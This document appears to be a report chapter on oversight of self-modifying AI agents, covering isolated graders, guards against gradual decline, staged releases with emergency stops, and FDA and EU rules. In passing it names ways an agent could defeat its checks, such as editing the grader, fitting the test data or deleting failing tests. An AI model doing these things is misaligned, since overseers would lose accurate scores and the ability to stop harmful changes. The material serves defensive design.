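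| Protected part | What goes wrong if the agent can change or read it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and reference answers | Scores no longer measure the work | Run the grader in a separate environment and check its digital fingerprint before each test |
| Confirmation data | Candidates fit the test questions | Keep the data under credentials that only the custodian holds |
| Acceptance code | A failed candidate goes into use | Let only this program authorise adoption, and only of the exact files it tested |
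| Error ledger | Failed tests disappear and later tests get too large an error allowance | Allow new entries but no edits, and record each test before its results arrive |
| Logs and transcripts | Nobody can reconstruct what the candidate did | Have the test environment write them to storage the agent cannot alter |

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent with many of these protections. Each proposer and each grader runs in a fresh sandbox, with network access off by default. The agent's sandbox never contains the grading code, private data or passwords. The system grades each solution itself, without relying on the agent's account of what it ran, and rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte. If a change produces an unusually large gain, the system holds it for review. This would delay some real breakthroughs, including the 40-point gain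 in *Self-Harness*, but a delay does little harm compared with adopting a change because of a broken grader.

These protections still leave the agent plenty of room to improve. It can rewrite its own checks for finished work, as long as a separate grader makes the final decision. SEA's agent writes tests from each bug report to guide its repairs. The system keeps a test only if the unrepaired code fails it, and the official tests are used only at the end. *L3M* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent that can work on its own source code, by assigning responsibility for the specification and evaluation criteria to someone other than the optimising agent.

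An isolated grader can still be inaccurate. In *Infinity Machine*, two graders written by the human operator had exploitable faults for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. The developer therefore needs both to isolate the grader and to compare its scores regularly with trusted ones.

An auditor can check the whole layer by damaging a copy of the incumbent and submitting it as an ordinary candidate with adoption switched off. The copy should fail, the ledger should show the error allowance it used, and the logs should contain the complete run. The auditor can also submit a second copy, damaged only in ways the everyday grader tends to miss, to test whether the reference procedure detects the damage.

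## Preventing gradual decline across accepted changes

An agent can get steadily worse even if every test gives the right answer. A non-inferiority margin permits a small loss, and the permitted losses add up if each candidate is compared with the version before it.

Drug researchers call gradual decline across accepted changes *bio-creep*. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), an article on migraine drugs, describes how it can happen. One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and a later trial shows that drug C is not much worse than B. If nobody compares C with A or with a placebo, the losses can build up unnoticed. Heart stents and valves carry the same risk when makers test each generation only against the previous one, according to *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*.

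Bio-creep may be uncommon in drug trials. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated one placebo-controlled trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials, and found that bio-creep was rare unless a drug's effect changed between trials, for example because patients who responded well had stopped enrolling. But each new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's advantage over a placebo, and the comparator was usually the approved drug with the highest estimated effect. An agent that compares each candidate only with the incumbent has neither safeguard, and it may go through hundreds of changes instead of ten.

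### How acceptable changes add up to a large loss

Feng and colleagues, who proposed the moving-window limit on bad approvals, studied bio-creep in software that diagnoses disease. They measured *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. They considered an update acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than 0.05.

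In one of their simulations, each update loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, and the next update swaps which measure loses and which gains. Every update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but each pair of updates lowers both measures by 0.0125. In the table, both measures start at 0.80.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the previous version? | Acceptable compared with the original? |
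|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | | |
| After 1 update | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | Yes | Yes |
| After 2 updates | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | Yes | No |
| After 8 updates | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | Yes | No |
| After 40 updates | 0.5500 | 0.5500 | Yes | No |

A well-meaning developer could cause a gradual decline across accepted changes by repeatedly making the software simpler or cheaper. An agent could do the same by shortening its own prompt to save tokens.

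The sample protocol for the coding agent guards against gradual decline by comparing each candidate's protected capabilities with those of version 1.0. Suppose each new candidate loses another 2 points at updating libraries, and the two versions being compared have different outcomes on one task in ten. If each candidate were compared with the incumbent, it would have a 64% chance of passing the 600-task test, however many had passed before. Compared with version 1.0, the first candidate would also have a 64% chance, but the second, 4 points down, would have a 12% chance, and the third 0.3%.

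### Six approval policies compared

Feng and colleagues compared six policies for approving updates:

- **Blind** approves everything.
- **Reset** tests each update against the latest approved version, with a 5% error rate.
- **Baseline** tests each update against the original, also with a 5% error rate.
- **BAC** tests each update against every version approved so far. It limits the *bad approval count*, the expected number of bad approvals in a window of time, to 0.2 in any 15 periods.
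- **BABR** uses the same tests but limits two ratios, the *bad approval and benchmark ratios*, to 0.2.
- **Fixed** keeps the original forever.

An approval is bad if the new version would be an unacceptable replacement for any version approved earlier. This definition treats gradual decline as an error even when each step is acceptable by itself.

In BABR, a *benchmark* is an approved version that has also beaten the previous benchmark with no allowance for loss. BABR uses two ratios. The first is the expected number of bad approvals in a window divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. The second replaces bad approvals with bad benchmarks, which are those that are not really better than their predecessors. If the first ratio is capped at 0.2, a developer who finds two new benchmarks in a window can have an expected 0.6 bad approvals, compared with 0.2 for a developer who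 finds none.

The ratios count benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals. For example, if one version scores 80% on both measures and another scores 82% and 78%, either is an acceptable replacement for the other, so a developer could switch between them indefinitely, gaining an approval each time.

BAC and BABR compare each update with earlier versions from oldest to newest and stop at the first failure. As with the tests of protected capabilities, each comparison can use the update's full error allowance. The extra comparisons take more computing. On 600 fresh tasks, comparing a candidate with ten earlier versions instead of one raises the number of attempts from 1,200 to 6,600.

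Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In the first simulation, the updates followed the alternating pattern above for 200 periods. In the second, they improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the developer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of data. In the fourth, each update improved both measures by 4 points over the latest approved version. The score in the table is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and the count of bad approvals is the highest average number in any window.

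| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Final score | Rises and falls: bad approvals | Final score | Growing data: bad approvals | Average score over the run | Large gains: average score over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Not reported | No better than guessing | 15.00 | 71% | 3.84 | 93% | 79% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 72% | 0.02 | 80% | 0.08 | 86% | 77% |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 78% | 6.30 | 75% | 0.10 | 86% | 78% |
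| BAC | 0 | 78% | 0 | 80% | 0.02 | 84% | 75% |
| BABR | 0 | 78% | 0 | 80% | 0.04 | 84% | 76% |
| Fixed | 0 | 79% | 0 | 70% | 0 | 63% | 68% |

No policy made a bad approval in the fourth simulation, where every update was a large improvement.

During the steady decline, Reset approved about nine updates and lost 7 points on both measures, while BAC and BABR approved about one. When quality rose and fell, Reset did as well as the stricter policies, but Baseline did badly. The original scored 70%, so once the software had reached about 80%, Baseline kept approving versions that were worse than the current one but still better than the original.

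A developer needs protection against both kinds of loss, because comparing candidates only with the incumbent allows slow decline, and comparing them only with the original allows the agent to lose later gains. BAC and BABR prevented both in these simulations, but their average scores were 1 to 3 points lower than those of Reset and Baseline when the updates were good. Fifty runs are too few to show that bad approvals under these policies are very rare. A policy that made a bad approval in 3% of runs would still have about a one-in-five chance of making none in 50.

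The guarantee for BAC and BABR covers only a moving window. Feng and colleagues say no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy operating in between.

### When the population changes

These guarantees also assume that the patients stay the same. In a fifth simulation, Feng and colleagues made performance rise and fall over time. BAC still worked if all versions rose and fell together, because inferior updates stayed inferior. It failed when the ranking of versions kept changing, because inferior updates looked better at certain moments. The software then averaged 69% over the run, compared with 71% if the developer had kept the original. In *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based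 software”*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) agreed with their commentators that policies like these need substantial extensions before anyone can use them safely.

In one extension, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), the software may decline to make a prediction but incurs a fixed penalty. A program runs several approval strategies side by side, ranging from approving every update to declining every case, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. For an agent, declining could mean passing the task to a person.

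The method guarantees that the expected loss, averaged over all periods, is at most the penalty for declining plus a chosen margin. The developer must know a limit on how much performance can shift from one period to the next. The developer must also obtain a random sample of current cases with correct answers in every period, which is hard if outcomes take months to appear.

The guarantee limits the average loss across periods, so a single approval or period can exceed the limit. For example, if declining a case counts as a loss of 0.10 and the margin is 0.06, the limit is 0.16. Ten periods with a loss of 0.20 and forty with a loss of 0.10 average 0.12, which is within the limit. The limit also depends on the loss assigned to declining, so software that declines most cases can meet it.

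In four simulations, Feng's method with 12 strategies did as well as or better than the best of four fixed strategies. It also did well on two real datasets. The first task was to predict deaths in hospital from intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019. The method's average loss was about 0.08, while the original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update had a slightly lower loss, 0.075, but would have been much riskier. The second task was to predict star ratings from Yelp reviews. An unchanged model's average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about ten years. Feng's method did almost as well as repeated statistical tests, the best strategy on that data.

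### Replacing the reference version

Baseline's failure shows why a developer may not want to keep version 1.0 as the reference forever. If a protected capability rises from 70% in version 1.0 to 85% in a later version, a rule that allows scores up to 5 points below version 1.0 would still let it fall to 65%. Version 1.0 may also become impossible to run, for instance because a company has withdrawn the model it uses.

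But the new reference will probably be a version the developer has already accepted, and it may be up to 5 points worse than the old one. Lonkar's *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore requires a *bridge test* before any replacement. The test compares the proposed reference directly with the current one on fresh tasks. The replacement goes ahead only if the lower confidence bound on the difference is at least −ρ, where ρ is a tolerance set in advance.

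Suppose the margin ε for candidates is 5 points, ρ is 2 points, and the developer replaces the reference three times. The difference between the current agent and version 1.0 is the sum of four differences: current agent minus version 4.0, 4.0 minus 3.0, 3.0 minus 2.0, and 2.0 minus 1.0. If all the test results are correct, the first difference is at least −5 and each of the others is at least −2. The total loss is therefore at most 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 points.

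| Reference in use | Largest total loss with bridge tests | Largest total loss without them |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 5 points | 5 points |
| Version 2.0 | 7 points | 10 points |
| Version 3.0 | 9 points | 15 points |
| Version 4.0 | 11 points | 20 points |

A narrow tolerance requires a large test. If the new reference is as good as the old one and the two get different outcomes on one task in ten, a bridge test with a 2-point tolerance needs about 2,600 tasks for 90% power at a 2.5% error rate. If the new reference is 3 points better, about 1,200 tasks are enough to show that it is no worse at all. A developer who replaces the reference only after such gains can set the tolerance ρ to zero and keep the limit at 5 points no matter how many replacements follow.

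Each bridge test must use part of the run's error budget, because a mistaken pass would weaken every later comparison. Adding losses across steps also requires the same measure and the same population of tasks at every step. If customers start sending different work, adding a 2-point loss on the old tasks to a 2-point loss on the new ones is not meaningful. Running both version 1.0 and the current agent on the new tasks is then better, provided version 1.0 still works.

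### Evidence from agents that accumulate rules

Real agents often propose changes that fix one thing and break another. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write rules for their own behaviour after a failure. A separate program that the agent cannot edit decides which rules to keep. Where possible, it replays up to three failed sessions and up to two protected ones with the new rule in force. The rule passes if it raises the target measure by at least 0.05 on one of the failed sessions and no measure falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed session.

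Across 16 runs with four models and three benchmarks, the agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the program kept 1,244. Replay led to 383 rejections. In 211 of them (55%), the rule had improved the failure it targeted but damaged something that previously worked, so a developer who checked only the target failure would have accepted it.

The true number of harmful rules could be higher or lower. The program checked at most two protected sessions at a time and did not choose them for relevance, so it probably missed some damage. But agents behave partly at random, and one unlucky replay is enough to reject a harmless rule. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would have given the same result.

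When replay was unavailable, the program checked whether the failure recurred in the next three sessions, but did not check protected behaviour. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was never possible, it rejected no rules.

The agents that could add rules had higher average task scores than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, although only two differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. The study did not include agents that kept every rule they wrote, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from filtering the rules.

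One run got worse as its rules accumulated. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks involving everyday apps, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.017 higher than the unmodified agent in the first quarter of the tasks and 0.016 lower in the last. Over the same period, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The large set of rules may have distracted the model, or some rules may have contradicted others, but the data are not enough to tell which.

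This is one of five runs for which Tayebati and colleagues report such figures. Even with no real decline, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of five runs would show a trend this strong. An agent using GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 rules to 47 on the same benchmark without a clear decline. The evidence that accumulated rules cause harm is therefore much weaker than the evidence that single rules can.

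The program's safeguard against accumulated damage replayed all stored cases with every active rule in force. It could not have caught this decline, because the stored cases came only from earlier failures and the safeguard tested for a drop of 0.05 on a single case, whereas the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. Replaying an old session may also not reproduce which rules the agent would look up in a new one.

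### Changes that are unsafe only in combination

Two changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose an agent's memory contains no bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group of people who may use any accounts stored there, and another adds an account. Bob can get into the account only if both updates are accepted, because the first gives him permission and the second gives him an account to use.

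Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such cases in an agent built on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model. They used existing methods to generate updates to its memory, prompts, skills and tools, without trying to make any of them harmful. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each alone and with both. They counted a pair as a failure only if the original agent was safe, each update was safe and useful alone, and the two together caused a violation.

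| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

In the groups of three, each update was safe on its own, and so was every pair. The rates vary with how closely the tasks in each benchmark are related, so they do not predict how often a particular agent would have this problem. The lowest rate, from the broadest set of tasks, could still matter for an agent that keeps hundreds of changes.

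Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten versions each of memory, instructions and tools, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 groups of three. One more tool adds 120 combinations. Retesting the whole agent after each update takes less work, but it can reveal a danger only if the test tasks happen to use the dangerous parts. In the experiments, a method based on whole-agent retesting missed 12 of the 43 unsafe pairs.

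Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of which parts of the agent could affect one another. When a task involves all the parts of a mapped combination, a monitoring program checks the next action before it takes effect. With this method, 3 of the 43 unsafe pairs remained unsafe, and the program checked 20% to 34% of actions. When every action was checked, one pair remained unsafe. A developer who cannot monitor actions this way can at least set limits that no update to a prompt or memory can change, such as a list of people who may use an account.

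### A schedule for retesting the whole agent

Besides testing each candidate, the developer therefore needs to compare the complete current version with the original at set intervals. The schedule below suits the coding agent. An agent that changes faster or can do more damage needs shorter intervals.

| When | Comparison | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | Complete candidate with the incumbent on the primary measure, and with the current reference on protected capabilities | The conditions in the sample protocol |
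| Every ten acceptances or three months, whichever comes first | Current version with version 1.0 and with the best earlier reference, on 850 fresh tasks for each protected capability and 850 from the agent's general work | Lower bound on every difference above −5 points |
| Before replacing the reference | Proposed reference with the current one, on about 2,600 tasks for each protected capability | Lower bound above −2 points |
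| After any change to permissions, memory or tools | Safety tests of the complete agent, including tasks that use the changed part together with older ones | No violation |
| Every year, and after a change of underlying model | Expert review of transcripts, protected capabilities, test tasks and accumulated rules | Written approval from the reviewers |

With 850 tasks, a version that has not declined has about a 90% chance of passing each comparison if one outcome in five differs between the two versions. False alarms will be fairly common across several comparisons, so the plan should allow one larger follow-up test on fresh tasks. The developer should stop accepting changes until that test is finished. The regular retests need no share of the error budget, because they can stop the series but cannot approve a candidate.

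If the follow-up confirms a loss, the developer can look for its cause by testing the version halfway through the accepted changes, then repeatedly halving the range. If a single change is responsible, four comparisons can find it among 16. If the loss came from many small changes or a combination of changes, removing one may not repair it, and returning to the last version that passed the full retest is safer. The developer therefore has to keep that version working, as well as version 1.0 and every later reference version, along with the models and tools they need.

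## Releasing accepted changes in stages and approving future changes in advance

A candidate that passes every test can still do damage once people depend on it. Subodh Lonkar's *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* warns that a candidate may fail under the load of live use or interact with tools in unexpected ways. A test can also miss rare failures. If a candidate deletes a customer's file on one task in 1,000, a 600-task test has a 55% chance of missing the problem. If it then handled 100,000 bug reports a year, it would delete a file about 100 times.

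Software companies reduce this risk with a *canary release*, in which a few users get the new version first. Under Lonkar's scheme, the incumbent remains the official version until the candidate has also passed this limited release.

### The stages of a release

A plan for the coding agent could look like this:

| Stage | What the candidate does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel trial | Works on copies of 1,000 live bug reports; no customer receives its repairs | No breach of a hard constraint; cost and running time within set limits |
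| Checked repairs | Handles 200 reports; an engineer checks each repair before the customer gets it | No repair that would have caused serious damage |
| Limited release | Handles 3,000 reports alone, while the incumbent handles about as many | No serious incident and no stop for harm |
| Full adoption | Handles all reports; the old incumbent stays ready for 60 days | |

The parallel trial, or *shadow mode*, tests the candidate on current work without putting customers at risk. It cannot show how customers react to the repairs. It is also less realistic for an agent that sends messages or changes records, because the messages get no replies and the records stay unchanged.

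The right stages depend on what the agent can do. Lonkar suggests that splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises documents. An agent that changes records may need a parallel trial or human approval of each action instead.

During the limited release, the developer can restrict the candidate's share of requests, customers, tools, data access, running time and spending. Some of these limits should apply to the whole release, because small amounts add up. A ceiling of $50 per report would allow $150,000 over 3,000 reports, whereas a ceiling of $500 a day would limit a two-week release to $7,000.

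The plan also states in advance what will end the release. Some conditions need no statistics. For example, a single unapproved network connection ends the release. Others concern rates, such as how often customers undo a repair, and need a statistical boundary that stays valid when a program checks it continuously.

Someone must have clear authority to stop the release. A program can stop it automatically when results cross a boundary, and any engineer on duty should be able to stop it if they suspect a problem. Only the release authority should be able to restart it. The developer could also sign a contract giving an outside auditor the power to stop a release. This would concede little, since the incumbent version can take over at once. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping emergency stops and authorisation checks for robots outside the software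 that the agent can edit. For any self-modifying agent, the program that stops a release needs the same protection as the grader.

### Why stopping for harm needs less evidence

A developer can mistakenly stop a good candidate, which causes a delay, or mistakenly keep a harmful one, which hurts customers. If the second mistake is nine times as bad as the first, stopping is the better choice once the probability of harm exceeds 10%. Waiting for the level of proof required for adoption before stopping a candidate would allow a lot of avoidable harm.

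The betting score described earlier can provide a boundary for each decision. Suppose a program assigns each live report to the candidate or the incumbent at random, with equal probability. It records a *reversal* the first time a customer has to undo a repair. If the two versions cause reversals equally often, each reversal is equally likely to come from either. The program keeps two scores, both starting at 1:

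1. The harm score rises by half when a reversal comes from the candidate and falls by half when it comes from the incumbent. The release stops if this score reaches 5.
2. The benefit score does the opposite. It must reach 40 before the developer can claim that the candidate causes fewer reversals.

A candidate that is no worse than the incumbent has at most a 20% chance of being stopped. One that is no better has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial. The table gives the number of reversals needed to reach each boundary.

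| Reversals from the other version | Candidate's reversals needed to stop the release | Incumbent's reversals needed to show a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 |

Suppose customers reverse 3% of the candidate's repairs and 1% of the incumbent's. The harm boundary then stops the release after an average of about 13 reversals, about 10 of them the candidate's. If the harm score had to reach 40 to stop the release, that would take about 30 reversals, 22 of them the candidate's.

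A 20% false alarm rate may be too high for a developer who releases many small changes. Raising the harm threshold from 5 to 20 would cut the rate to 5%. As with the regular retests, neither threshold uses any of the error budget. After a false alarm, the developer can resubmit the same version as a new candidate.

The candidate has already shown its benefit on the confirmation data, so it normally only has to complete the planned number of reports without a stop, not reach the benefit boundary again. The number of reports determines how low a rate of serious incidents the release can rule out. If 3,000 reports pass without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reports without a serious incident.

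### Keeping the released version fixed

The candidate must not modify itself during the limited release. If it does so after 1,000 reports, the results from those reports apply to a version that no longer exists, and the version now serving customers has never passed a confirmation test. Lonkar would treat each modified version as a new candidate unless a separate method justifies letting the agent learn during the release.

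The freeze has to include memory, because an agent that saves a lesson after each task changes with every report it handles. The developer can store these lessons separately and give them to the proposer as development data. The proposer can keep building candidates during the freeze, but any that pass against the old incumbent will need another test if the released version replaces it.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

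*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. Restoring an old prompt takes seconds, but a larger change may have altered the tools, the request routing settings or the format of the agent's memory. The incumbent may be unable to read memory that the candidate has converted to a new format. Lonkar therefore wants a tested recovery procedure, which may include a snapshot of the memory and the matching tool versions. The developer should practise it before the release.

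Rollback does not reverse what the candidate has already done. Wei and colleagues point out that restoring a robot's software cannot undo an injury or wear to its parts, and that restoring clinical software cannot bring back a missed chance to treat a patient. For the coding agent, a leaked password stays leaked, and customers may have built new features on a faulty repair. Notes the candidate wrote to shared memory can also keep influencing the restored incumbent.

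Some damage can be fixed by other means. If the log records which version made each repair, the company can find the affected customers and send corrections. Actions with no remedy, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file, should require human approval no matter how well the candidate performed in testing.

### US plans for changes to medical devices

If a regulator had to review every change, an agent that proposes dozens a day would soon have to stop modifying itself. Medical regulators face a milder version of this problem with diagnostic software that manufacturers retrain on new data. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application.

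Congress created the legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) brought the agency's own rules into line. Section 515C covers all kinds of medical device. The guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025 to replace a first final version from December 2024. Both call for a plan with three parts, which FDA's December 2024 version describes in detail:

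- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and says whether people or software will put it into effect, how often, and whether it will be the same for all users.
- The *modification protocol* sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the procedure for updating devices and informing users.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effects of the changes on one another, and their combined effect.

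Much of this resembles the safeguards already described for agents. The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one to guard against gradual decline. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change, but it may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception could be abused. The sample protocol for the coding agent is stricter because it treats any repeat as a new candidate.

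The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must still follow the law behind it. A manufacturer will probably need a new application before making a significant change outside its plan, and will generally need one to change the plan itself. If it departs from the plan without a new application, the FDA may go to court to have the product seized or its sale stopped.

One hypothetical example in the guidance is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. A retrained model that meets both conditions can go into use. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to market that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

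A real plan covers Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under this plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, which guards against gradual decline in performance. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also had to confirm that the update was not inferior to the previous version in patient subgroups.

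*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan. The researchers who did the count could not identify what was keeping manufacturers from using these plans. Only 72% of the plans contained all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts above and a plan for notifying users.

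### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, education and some regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, it makes an exception for changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

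The Act does not specify how detailed that description must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A provider could try to describe a broad class of changes, but an authority might later decide that one of them was a substantial modification. It is also unclear whether an agent that rewrites its harness but not its model counts as a system that continues to learn.

The rule will have little practical effect before December 2027. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 43 is in section 5, outside the postponed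 sections, but an assessment would cover little until the postponed requirements apply.

European medical device law has no comparable mechanism yet. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose AI never changes. The reform would introduce change control plans, but only for changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

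### Approving kinds of change for an agent

The developer of a self-modifying agent cannot list its future changes, which is what these plans normally require. The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends "only a limited number of modifications that are specific". Instead, a plan for an agent would have to set limits on the kind of change, on the agent's permissions and on the evidence required. The following plan could suit the coding agent:

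| | Approved in advance | Needs separate review |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | Edits to prompts, the order of work steps and tools that only read data | A new model; tools that write outside the working copy; changes to how the agent generates candidates |
| Permissions | The same as before, or fewer | Any new permission or data source, or a higher spending limit |
| Purpose | Repairing bugs in customers' code | Any other work, including the use of an ability that appears unexpectedly |
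| Evidence | Every test in the sample protocol, safety tests of the complete agent and a staged release | Any change to the tests, margins or error budget |
| Duration | 20 accepted changes or one year | Renewal after an expert review |

A program can check most of these limits by comparing the candidate's files and permissions with the incumbent's, but a person must read transcripts to check the purpose limit. Lonkar recommends assigning each change to a risk level before its evaluation, so that nobody can reclassify a risky change after seeing good results.

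The main argument for such a plan is that the evidence for a change can matter more than whether the change was listed in advance. An acceptance rule depends on a candidate's results, so it works the same way whether or not anyone foresaw the edit. Feng and colleagues designed their approval policies for arbitrary modifications on this basis. The FDA's guidance is partly compatible with the idea. It states that "more comprehensive testing can potentially support a broader set of proposed modifications", and the FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests setting boundaries for them. Without advance approval, a developer would have to choose between reviewing every small edit and forbidding the agent to change.

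The strongest objection is that limiting which files an agent may edit barely limits its behaviour. One new sentence in a prompt could lead a coding agent to delete failing tests instead of fixing the bug. Even a badly retrained diagnostic model still only takes in a scan and returns a diagnosis, whereas an agent that can run commands can do anything its permissions allow. Nobody can write a meaningful impact assessment for edits that do not exist yet. Edits that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, as Zhang and colleagues found.

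Unexpected abilities are also harder to contain in an agent. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the manufacturer can choose not to market the model's new ability to predict instability, but an agent may start using a new ability before anyone notices it. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that "creating capabilities must not confer authority", so building a new tool should not by itself give an agent permission to use it on anything new.

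Existing law gives little support to a plan this broad. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that an approved US plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". Regulators also have little experience with narrower plans. Monitoring after approval is weak too. *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI in use, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because it is not a reportable event. A plan for an agent would therefore have to require regular reports of the full retests described in the previous section.

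Tests can miss rare or unforeseen behaviour, so the permissions have to limit the worst that an untested edit could do. Advance approval is therefore reasonable for a coding agent that works on a copy, with customers reviewing each repair before they use it. It is much harder to justify for an agent that can move money or change a patient's treatment, because a single bad action could do serious harm before anyone could stop it.
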